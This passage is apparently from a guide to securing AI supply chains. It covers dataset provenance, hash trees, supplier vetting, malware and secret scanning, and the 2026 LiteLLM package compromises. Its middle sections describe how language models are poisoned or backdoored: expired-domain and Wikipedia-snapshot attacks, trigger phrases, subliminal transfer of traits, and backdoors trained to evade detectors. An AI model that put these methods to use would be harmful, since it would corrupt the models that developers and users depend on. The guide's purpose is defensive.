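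Two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). All three licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and copyright notice. A scanner found the full licence text in only 3.5 per cent of the datasets, and both the text and the notice in 2.3 per cent. Many of the owners would probably not object to reuse, but a label on a web page is weak evidence that they permit it.

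In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application and found that 62.3 per cent passed through at least one item with no declared licence. One popular language model has an Apache-2.0 label, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence. The gaps are concentrated in a few famous datasets. The top tenth of datasets with no licence accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model trained on such a dataset then acquired a definite licence. If someone traced those few datasets properly and published the results, thousands of developers could reuse the work.

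The study could include only the 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face whose makers declare their training data. For the rest, an outsider has no list of datasets to start from. All these audits examined licences rather than tampering, but a licence is among the easiest facts to record, so a dataset without one probably has other gaps in its recorded history.

### Why a list of web addresses is not a dataset

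LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION, is a list of about five billion web addresses of images, with captions. Publishers use lists like this because storing the images would be expensive and could raise privacy or copyright problems. Developers who download the images at different times can get different data from the same list.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them. The buyer controls whatever a developer receives from the old picture addresses. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent, or about 40,000 pictures, of LAION-400M, a smaller list from the same publisher. The price was similar for COYO-700M, another image list. Collecting its addresses had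 taken nearly a year, so some of its domains had already expired on the day it came out.

The researchers bought expired domains from ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 pictures from LAION-400M with poisoned ones, choosing only addresses on domains that they could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a model on the altered dataset, and the attack made it misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

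Datasets that contain the actual content can have a similar weakness if their publisher copies that content on a predictable schedule. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues could predict roughly when the copying program would reach each page. An attacker could insert false text just beforehand, and the snapshot would keep it even if an editor removed it from the live page minutes later. They estimated that the attack could work for 6.5 per cent of English articles, although limits on editing would probably lower the figure. They proposed copying pages in random order or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors corrected it.

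Publishers of six image datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, have since added a SHA-256 hash for each picture. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, but users have to switch it on. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no such hashes. Two older face datasets included hashes, but most of the scripts people used to download the pictures didn't check them.

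Strict checking also discards usable data, because websites resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Rejecting every mismatch would leave a developer with a third of the original dataset, while accepting mismatches would leave no proof of what changed. Looking through the changed pictures helps only a little, since a poisoned picture can look ordinary. It is better to get a stored copy from the publisher, if the publisher has one. Otherwise, the developer should save the pictures from a single download and hash them, so that there is at least a fixed dataset to examine.

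### Hashing 1,000 files into one tree

A single hash of a large archive shows whether anything in it changed, but not which file. A tree of hashes, usually called a Merkle tree, can identify the changed file and still adds only one short value to the pedigree.

Suppose the cat company stores its training data as 1,000 files. A program puts them in a fixed order and hashes each one together with its name. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 500 new hashes. It repeats the process to get 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. When a level has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unchanged. The final hash is called the root, and it depends on every file. The whole tree contains 1,999 hashes.

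If someone alters one pixel in file 417, the file's hash changes, and so does the hash above it at each of the ten higher levels, up to the root. The other 1,988 hashes stay the same. An engineer with the old and new trees can start at the root and follow the changed hashes down to file 417 without comparing all 1,000 files. Adding or removing a file can change how the hashes are paired, which alters far more of the tree, so the company should treat the result as a new version of the dataset.

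The tree also lets the company prove to an auditor that file 417 belongs to the dataset without handing over the other 999 files. The auditor needs the file with its name, the root from the pedigree and these ten hashes:

| Step | Hash the company supplies | Files it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File 418 | 1 |
| 2 | Files 419–420 | 2 |
| 3 | Files 421–424 | 4 |
| 4 | Files 425–432 | 8 |
| 5 | Files 433–448 | 16 |
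| 6 | Files 385–416 | 32 |
| 7 | Files 449–512 | 64 |
| 8 | Files 257–384 | 128 |
| 9 | Files 1–256 | 256 |
| 10 | Files 513–1,000 | 488 |

The auditor hashes file 417, joins the result to the first hash in the table, and hashes the pair, then repeats this with each remaining hash in the table, keeping the left and right halves in order. If the last result equals the root, the file was in the dataset. Faking a match would require finding different data with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256. Ten hashes are enough because each step roughly doubles the number of files covered, and ten doublings reach 1,024. A billion files would need about 30 hashes.

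The auditor must get the root hash from a source the company can't secretly change. Otherwise, the company could build a new hash tree around a different file. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs for web datasets, so that a publisher couldn't give different users different lists without being noticed.

### Vetting data suppliers and labelling contractors

A company that buys data or pays for labels can ask for most of this information before signing a contract. Sherman calls this approach "Know Your Supplier", after the checks that banks make on their customers. The table lists questions for a data supplier or labelling contractor, with a matching contract term for each.

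| Question | A useful answer | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from, and who gave permission? | Named sources, collection dates and copies of the terms | The supplier guarantees the list and pays for losses if it is false |
| Who else handles the data? | Each subcontractor, its country and its task | New subcontractors need the buyer's consent and accept the same duties |
| Who labelled each item? | A code for each worker, without a name | The codes arrive with the labels |
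| Do labellers use AI tools? | The model, version and prompts, or a ban and the way the contractor enforces it | The contractor marks every machine-written label |
| How can we check the delivery? | A signed list of file hashes | Delivery is incomplete without it |
| What happens if you find a fault? | A named contact and an account of past incidents | The supplier reports faults within 72 hours and identifies the affected records |

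The worker codes are easy to leave out and hard to reconstruct later. Without a code on each label, the buyer can't remove the work of a labeller who turns out to have answered at random or mislabelled pictures on purpose. Croissant can store these codes, though its example also includes the labeller's age and gender, which aren't needed for a security trace.

Australian-led guidance on AI supply chains, first published in October 2025 with agencies from seven other countries, makes several of the same recommendations. Buyers should examine a vendor's security, data handling and suppliers, and require it to report incidents as soon as it discovers them. Contracts might include audit rights, continuity requirements, limits on training with the customer's data, and a clear division of security duties. The guidance also advises buyers to keep outside data on isolated machines until they have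 tested it. A contractor's own systems deserve the same scrutiny. Hackers breached Mercor, for example, which sold training data to AI developers.

A contractual guarantee may bring in money after a failure, but it won't repair the model, and a small supplier may be unable to pay. A volunteer who posts a free dataset has signed no contract. The buyer can still ask the questions, and should record any refusal or failure to reply, with the date.

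### When a publisher withdraws a dataset

In December 2023 LAION withdrew LAION-5B after researchers at Stanford University reported that it included links to suspected child sexual abuse images. All developers that had used the dataset then had to find out whether they held any of that material and which of their models had been trained on it.

A dataset's name alone did not reliably show whether the recall affected it. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely downloaded the largest image lists whole and more often used smaller datasets drawn from them, such as LAION-Aesthetics. A developer whose inventory listed only LAION-Aesthetics could search it for "LAION-5B", find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the recall did not apply. A pedigree that named the parent dataset would have prevented this mistake.

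The download record would show which pictures the developer had obtained. Some links had probably stopped working before the developer fetched the pictures, so two users of the same list could hold different material. If the record included a hash for each picture, the developer could compare its files with a list of known illegal images without anyone opening them. Ideally it would take legal advice first, since keeping or copying such files can itself be a crime. The pedigree should also show where copies and backups are, and which models the developer trained on which version. The developer would have to delete the pictures and decide whether to withdraw or retrain those models.

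Publishers also withdraw datasets over copyright. Jewitt and colleagues recount that Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence label until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. In a later American case against Anthropic, a court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A developer facing a similar claim would need to show where it got each copy, whether it still had the copy, and which models it had trained on it.

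The cat company could answer these questions for the photographs it downloaded itself. It would have to rely on what the other group had disclosed about the general image model it started from. If that group had not published a list of training datasets, the company could only ask which ones were used, and tell its customers that it did not know.

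## Checking a dataset for security problems

A dataset with a complete history can still contain malware, passwords or poisoned examples, so the company also has to examine the data. It makes sense to check first for anything that could harm the machine running the checks, and to leave poisoning, the hardest problem, until last. For every check, the due-diligence record needs to include the date, the hash of the copy examined, the tool and its version, and the result.

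### Files that can run code

An engineer should first open the dataset on an isolated machine with no network connection and no stored passwords. She checks that each file's contents match its extension, because a program can be named "cat_0417.jpg". She then runs a malware scanner on every file, including those inside archives. She also looks for formats that can run code when opened, such as spreadsheets with macros and some files of saved Python objects. Model files can pose the same danger.

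Many datasets come with a loading script, a short program that downloads, unpacks and arranges the data. The script runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, so somebody should read it first. It is often safer to skip the script and convert the data to a plain format such as CSV.

Scanners detect malware that someone has already reported. They can miss new malware, a script that downloads its harmful code later, or a malformed image that exploits an undiscovered flaw in the software that opens it. The record should list the file types with a count of each, the date of the scanner's malware definitions, and the hash of every script. It should also name the person who read each script and state whether anyone ran it.

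### Passwords, keys and personal data

People often publish passwords and access keys by accident in web pages and code, and web crawlers copy them. In February 2025 Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for such secrets, reported finding nearly 12,000 that still worked in one archive from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages for public use. A model trained on such an archive may memorise a secret and repeat it to a stranger.

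Secret scanners look for strings that match particular companies' key formats and for strings that look random. They miss passwords made of ordinary words, and they miss text in images unless another tool extracts it first. Some scanners try each key to see whether it still works, but using someone else's key may be illegal, so the company should get legal advice before turning this feature on. The record needs to include the type and location of each secret and what the company did about it, but it must never include the secret itself.

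Similar tools find email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and faces. Photographs may also contain hidden location data. The tools are weaker at spotting people whom a reader could identify by combining details, such as a job, a village and an illness. They also can't tell whether a contract or an export rule restricts a file; that information belongs in the provenance record. The company should record what kinds of personal data it found, how many records it removed, and how many mistakes the tool made on a sample checked by hand.

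### Duplicates and anomalies

Tools find exact duplicates by comparing hashes, and near-duplicates by comparing overlapping runs of words or simplified versions of pictures. Duplicates matter for security because repeated records have more influence on a model, and because a picture in both the training and test sets makes the test too easy. A cluster of near-identical records may also come from an attacker who used a template.

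Anomaly checks flag records that differ from the rest, such as a sudden rise in uploads from one account or a rare phrase that always appears with the same label. They miss poisoned records that resemble ordinary data, and they can remove good data because it is rare. A filter trained on photographs of common cat breeds might discard every photograph of a hairless cat. Engineers should record the threshold they used and keep a list of what they removed, so that somebody can reverse a bad decision.

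### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Poisoning is harder to find, partly because an attacker may need very little poisoned data. The best-known evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger models more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document combined ordinary text with a trigger phrase and gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

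One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They regarded a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and the trigger caused a rise of more than 200. Similarly, when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed.

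Gibberish is a nuisance, and a model easily learns to produce it. In its summary, Anthropic limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

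*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned data. The researchers tried to make an AI agent issue an attacker's command on the user's computer by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. After clean post-training, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. With 250 poisoned documents the attack failed in every run, although the researchers ran each of those settings only once.

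The success of a poisoning attack can depend on either the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to plant a hidden action. No attempt worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and a larger clean dataset gave no protection. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the share mattered more for a subtler attack, in which 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A developer therefore can't treat 250, or any other number, as a threshold for safety.

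An attacker also has to get the poison into the dataset, for example by buying expired web addresses or posting comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated the second method without posting anything. They detected comments on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the comments they inserted, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying the three gives 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, though a program could post the comments.

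Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish like that in the 250-document study but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a dataset has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a reviewer reads 100,000 chosen at random. Each poisoned document has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the reviewer sees none of them is 0.999^250, or about 78 per cent.

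Even if the sample contains a poisoned document, the reviewer must recognise it. If she spots half of the poisoned documents she reads, her chance of finding any falls to about 12 per cent. Reading the sample at one minute per document would take her about ten months of full-time work. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned document, she would need a sample of about 1.2 million documents, which would take about ten years to read.

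Finding no poison in a random sample only limits how much the dataset is likely to contain. If the company read 100,000 documents and found none poisoned, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3,000 of the 100 million are poisoned, provided the reviewer would have recognised every poisoned document. That limit is twelve times the number the attacker used. Random samples are much better for finding common faults, such as wrong labels.

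The company can improve its odds of finding bad examples by also checking suspicious groups, such as records from a new supplier, but this provides little evidence about the rest of the dataset. It can measure how well the reviewer detects bad examples by secretly planting known ones in her sample. The record should give the sample size, how the company chose it, what the reviewer was looking for, and how many of the planted examples she found.

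### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a reviewer who read every record could miss some problems. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an example, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining answers. After fine-tuning, the student named owls as its favourite animal far more often, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

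Their explanation depends on the student starting with the same weights as the teacher. Learning to imitate the teacher's output on any subject then tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, so the student can acquire the teacher's preference for owls by training on its numbers.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though not in every model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, saw it clearly in a Qwen model, less in a Gemma model, and hardly at all in Ministral. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from control numbers. It scored 0.53, and random guessing would score 0.5. A better classifier might do better, but a person reading the numbers would have little chance of telling them apart.

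In the original experiments, the trait did not pass between models with different bases. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later reported some transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data or designs, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than any comparison model, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. Between two different designs, the figures were 14 per cent and 2.5 points.

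The training method also affects how strongly a student model picks up its teacher's preferences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a teacher model that favoured cats. One student, trained by adjusting all its weights, named cats 3 per cent of the time. Another, trained with a small adapter that restricts how the weights can change, named cats 87 per cent of the time. Small developers often use adapters to save money.

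Traits more serious than a fondness for cats can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word or number, which contain more information than the finished text in most datasets. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) showed that a trait can also pass through the scores that one model gives another model's answers.

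For this kind of risk, provenance is better evidence than inspection. The pedigree should record the model that generated the data, the prompts used, that model's base model, and any model that graded the data. If the company plans to fine-tune the same base model, the data could pass hidden traits to the new model. The company can then choose data from an unrelated model, or look for unexpected behaviour when it tests the finished product. However, provenance doesn't show whether the generating model had a harmful trait, and the supplier may not know.

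Using an unrelated model is not a complete defence either. Draganov and colleagues used a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, to write short answers to ordinary questions, then removed every answer that seemed to show the preference. Models from other families still acquired it when trained on the remaining answers. According to Feng and colleagues, later research found that these answers keep subtle traces of the preference that people and language models can often spot. Inspection may therefore be more useful for text than for lists of numbers.

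### How well detectors perform

Filters are good at catching crude data poisoning. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) showed that a language-model judge could reliably spot older attacks, which often put a strange word in an awkward place. Draganov and colleagues caught every example of one older attack with a word-frequency filter and with a language-model judge. But neither filter flagged more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples from the researchers' own attack, even when they gave the judge a full description of the method. The filters wrongly flagged clean data at about the same rate.

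Other filters have done no better against poison that looks ordinary:

- For *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers tried a filter that looks for unusually unpredictable text. When they allowed it to flag up to 5 per cent of clean examples, it caught 2.8 per cent of one poisoned set and none of another. The poisoned text was *more* predictable than the clean text.
- For *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones. Most of the filter settings they tried found none of the poison, and the best still missed more than half.

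An attacker can run a public filter at home and keep only the poison that passes.

The company can also scan the trained model for a backdoor, though results vary widely with the test. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, reports that one scanner achieved a perfect score on a round of the programme's test models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that researchers who could see only a model's answers found triggers in 0 to 7 per cent of attempts. *ToxScreen* (2026) warns that the standard tests for such detectors cover only a limited range of attacks, so a perfect score may not carry over to a new attack.

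*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports one of the more promising results. Given a one-page summary of how each fine-tuning update had changed another model's weights, a language model flagged 40 of the 47 updates with a backdoor and only 7 of the 320 clean ones. Even so, if one update in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 26 of every 27 alarms would be false. When told that the suspicious behaviour was intentional, the reviewing model flagged only one of the 47, so a supplier's false explanation might be enough to defeat the check.

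Attackers can also train a model to hide its backdoor from detectors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), this worked against detectors that look for unusual activity inside the model. The paper's own method used different evidence and still detected the backdoor perfectly, but the model had not been trained to evade that method.

A detector's result means little unless the record also includes the detector's threshold, its false alarm rate, and the kinds of attack it is known to catch. The company can check which attacks the detector catches by adding poisoned examples to a copy of its own dataset and running the detector on the copy.

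### What the 2025 government guidance recommends

The main official advice on these problems is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, where the data a model receives in use gradually diverges from its training data.

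The guidance recommends ten general practices: use reliable sources and track provenance, check integrity with hashes, sign each revision, work on trusted infrastructure, classify data and limit access to it, encrypt it, store it securely, use privacy-preserving techniques, erase old drives properly, and keep reassessing the risks. Before accepting an outside dataset, organisations should check it as far as possible for malicious or inaccurate material and sign the copy they accept. They should also consider asking the provider to certify that it contains no *known* compromised data. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled datasets for now.

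The advice on provenance and integrity has held up better than the advice on detecting poison. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that this made little difference to their attacks. The agencies also treat an abrupt change in a model's performance as a likely sign of an attack and a gradual change as a sign of drift, but a backdoored model may show no change until someone uses the trigger. The agencies recognise that filtering is limited, calling it "a best-effort endeavor", and want providers to supply test results showing how well their filters work.

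### Wording the security status

The security status in a pedigree is a short summary of these checks for people who may never see the full record. Here is a bad one for the cat company's training photographs:

> Scanned and verified. Free from malware, leaked secrets and poisoning.

Nobody could know that. The entry also doesn't say which copy the company checked, or when and how. A better entry might read:

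> We checked version 1.0 of the training photographs (60,000 pictures, SHA-256 91af…27d0) on 12–14 March. The malware scanner (version 8.1, with definitions from 12 March) found nothing, and nobody ran the loading script. The secrets scanner (version 3.2) found none in the captions or hidden file data, but we did not check text inside the pictures. To look for poisoning, an engineer examined 3,000 pictures chosen at random. She found 41 wrong labels, with no pattern, and no added marks. If 60 or more pictures in the dataset had marks that she could recognise, a sample of this size would have included at least one about 95 per cent of the time. We did not check for changes too small to see. We do not know the origin of the pictures that came from an older university dataset.

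This entry is less reassuring, but a buyer can use it. She can compare the hash with her own copy, repeat the malware scan with newer definitions, and decide whether up to 60 marked pictures would matter for her product. She also knows which checks were not done, because the entry lists them as "not checked" rather than "found none".

A dataset's status should avoid words such as "clean", "safe" and "verified", because they make claims about the dataset itself, and the company knows only the results of its checks. The status applies only to the copy that was checked, as of the date of the check. If the dataset's makers release version 1.1, its entry should start as "not checked", even if they changed only a few pictures.

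## Vetting code libraries, model files and build tools

The company has to vet code libraries before installing them on any important machine, because malicious code can do harm as soon as it runs. Model files and build tools need the same vetting, because many of them also run code.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate attacks

A vulnerability is an accidental flaw that may go unnoticed for years, but once an advisory appears, users can usually fix the problem by upgrading. Malicious code is added deliberately, often in a new release before any advisory exists, and the usual remedy is to go back to an older version. A company that always installs the newest release gets fixes quickly but is also among the first to install malware.

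LiteLLM, a popular open-source package that lets a program use more than 100 language-model services through one interface, had both malware and a vulnerability in 2026. After attackers published two malicious versions in March, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) advised users to choose version 1.82.6 or earlier until a newer verified release was ready, and marked 1.82.6 as "clean". That version was free of malware, but LiteLLM later published an advisory for a database flaw, CVE-2026-42208, that affects versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. (CVE is the public numbering system for vulnerabilities.) Anyone who installed 1.82.6 in March and didn't update it was then running code with a known vulnerability. A pedigree should therefore have separate entries for malware and vulnerabilities, each with its own date.

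Neither kind of check will find mistakes in how a company sets up the software. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

### The vetting procedure

| Step | What the engineer does | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the publisher | Follows the link from the project's own website and compares the spelling of the name | The package's address, the publishing account and the date |
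| Pin the version and hash | Fixes the exact files in a lock file, which the installer must obey | The lock file |
| Check advisories | Searches for the package and all its dependencies by version | The databases searched, the date, and a decision on each match |
| Scan for malicious code | Runs a malware scanner and compares the package with its public source code | The scanner's version and result, and any difference she can't explain |
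| Wait | Leaves new releases alone for a fixed number of days | The release date, the adoption date and the reason for any exception |
| Limit access | Builds on a machine that has few credentials and can contact few network addresses | What the build could reach |

Confirming who published a package mainly protects against impostors. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python packages, receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the site arrives in new packages, including some whose names closely resemble popular ones. Checking the publisher does not protect against an attacker who takes over the real package.

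Pinning means fixing an exact version, and ideally its hash, so that a build can't silently take a newer one. The hash matters because a version can consist of several files, and someone might add another later. Willison (2026) notes that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which reduces this risk. A list of version numbers alone is not a lock file, and PyPI warns that "pip freeze", which many Python developers use to save such a list, doesn't record hashes.

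The rule of pinning exact versions also applies to build tools. Developers often refer to a tool by a tag, a readable label such as "v2", but whoever controls the tool's repository can move the tag to different code. A commit hash always identifies the same code. But pinning preserves any faults in the chosen version, so the company needs to search for advisories again at each release, even if the lock file hasn't changed.

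An engineer can check a package against its source by unpacking the file that users install and comparing it with the code the project published under the same version number. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, recommends both this check and a private mirror, which is a company's own store of packages that serves only approved versions. The mirror's logs also provide a record of which machine installed what, and when.

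Access limits protect the company if every other check fails. An engineer might run the tests on one machine and publish releases from another, keeping the publishing password off the test machine. She should also list the few addresses the build needs to contact and block the rest.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group hosted by OASIS Open, asks for much the same in its risk map, which builds on a framework Google donated in 2025. Its controls include keeping an inventory of models, data and code, restricting access to them, protecting their integrity, and using tools with secure default settings. The controls cover datasets and weights as well as code, so a company can use one checklist for all its components. They are broad, though, so the company still has to choose its own waiting period and decide which differences to investigate.

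### Deciding whether an advisory matters

A vulnerability scanner can report dozens of matches for one product. Many will be harmless in that product, perhaps because it never uses the faulty part of the package. Engineers can rarely upgrade everything at once, so they have to triage the matches.

A supplier can publish its conclusions as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a machine-readable format for stating whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. The possible statuses are "not affected", "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". A "not affected" status should come with a reason a customer can check, such as that the product doesn't contain the vulnerable code or never runs it.

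The flaw CVE-2026-35030 let attackers bypass LiteLLM's login, but only if the operator had turned on an optional login method that is off by default. A company that had left it off could truthfully answer "not affected". If an engineer turned it on six months later, that answer would become false even though the version and hash had not changed. The VEX entry should therefore name the setting, and someone should check it before each release.

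Similar reasoning works for malicious packages. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of "mistralai", the package that programs use to contact the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM told its users that it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs that package. A customer could confirm this from an SBOM or the source code, but would have to trust a bare statement that LiteLLM was "not impacted". LiteLLM also told users who had installed the package themselves, for other programs on the same machine, to follow Mistral's advice.

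### The first LiteLLM compromise, March 2026

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's maintainers ran whenever they built a release. On 19 March, attackers changed the tags in a Trivy repository to point to a malicious version, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build script always installed the newest version of Trivy instead of a pinned one, and did not check its hash.

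In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name two other causes. All the build steps shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing releases were stored there permanently, so the scanner could read all of them even though it didn't need any.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. They uploaded version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both versions collected passwords, access keys and other secrets from the user's machine and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. The malicious code in the second version ran whenever Python started, even if the program being run didn't use LiteLLM.

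A mistake in the attackers' code helped expose them. The code kept starting new copies of itself until one user's machine ran out of memory, and he traced the problem to the package he had just installed. Without that mistake, the malware might have gone undetected for much longer.

LiteLLM reports that the two versions were public for about 40 minutes. PyPI, which quarantined them, measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM normally averages about 1,700 a minute for all its versions together. An even wider window is safer for searching old build logs, because LiteLLM asks people who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check.

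PyPI also used the download rate to estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations had no pinned version and took the newest release. Some of those affected had never chosen LiteLLM, because another package, such as a framework for building AI agents, had installed it as a dependency. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a bundle of the program and everything it needs) were safe, since the image used pinned dependencies and did not rely on the malicious PyPI packages.

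The maintainers removed the malicious versions and replaced their credentials. They compared earlier releases with the public source code and published a table of hashes for those that matched. The table covers 20 PyPI releases, going back to version 1.81.3, so anyone using an older release would have to do the comparison themselves. A new version, 1.83.0, was ready on 30 March.

The wider damage is harder to measure. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a campaign that spread from Trivy to several other packages, including, on 27 March, telnyx, a Python package for a communications service. Attackers can use credentials stolen from one victim to publish malware under another's name. In August, Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported that the malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed credentials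 from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. These figures estimate exposure, and attackers may not have used every exposed credential.

Mercor, the data supplier that hackers breached, said it was one of the companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise, and lawsuits followed. A supplier might know exactly who labelled every record and still lose customers' files through a package an engineer installed.

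### The second compromise, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes isolated machines for tests, a separate repository for releases, and signed container images. LiteLLM also adopted Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that gives an approved release process a short-lived publishing password instead of a permanent one. In October an attacker published malware through LiteLLM's new release process.

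Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack back to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file and identified the key as one to cancel, but never cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and steal an access token that gave owner-level control over all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories.

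The attacker tried to make the release process build from a malicious copy of the code but couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release fixes more often. This allowed the attacker to approve the release with a second stolen token. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

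On 21 October, LiteLLM's own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. It was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC, and the last container image stayed up until 14:20. The official image had been the safe choice in March, but this time it contained the malware, as did the image tagged "latest", which many users install by default. People who had pinned an older image were safe.

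*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Downloads are a poor count of victims because, as *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) notes, they include copies made by mirrors and automated caches. Still, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

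LiteLLM found the problem on its own and knew what to do about it, but failed to cancel the key. In a due-diligence record, an entry such as "key exposed, needs cancelling" should therefore stay open until someone has tried the old key and confirmed that it no longer works.

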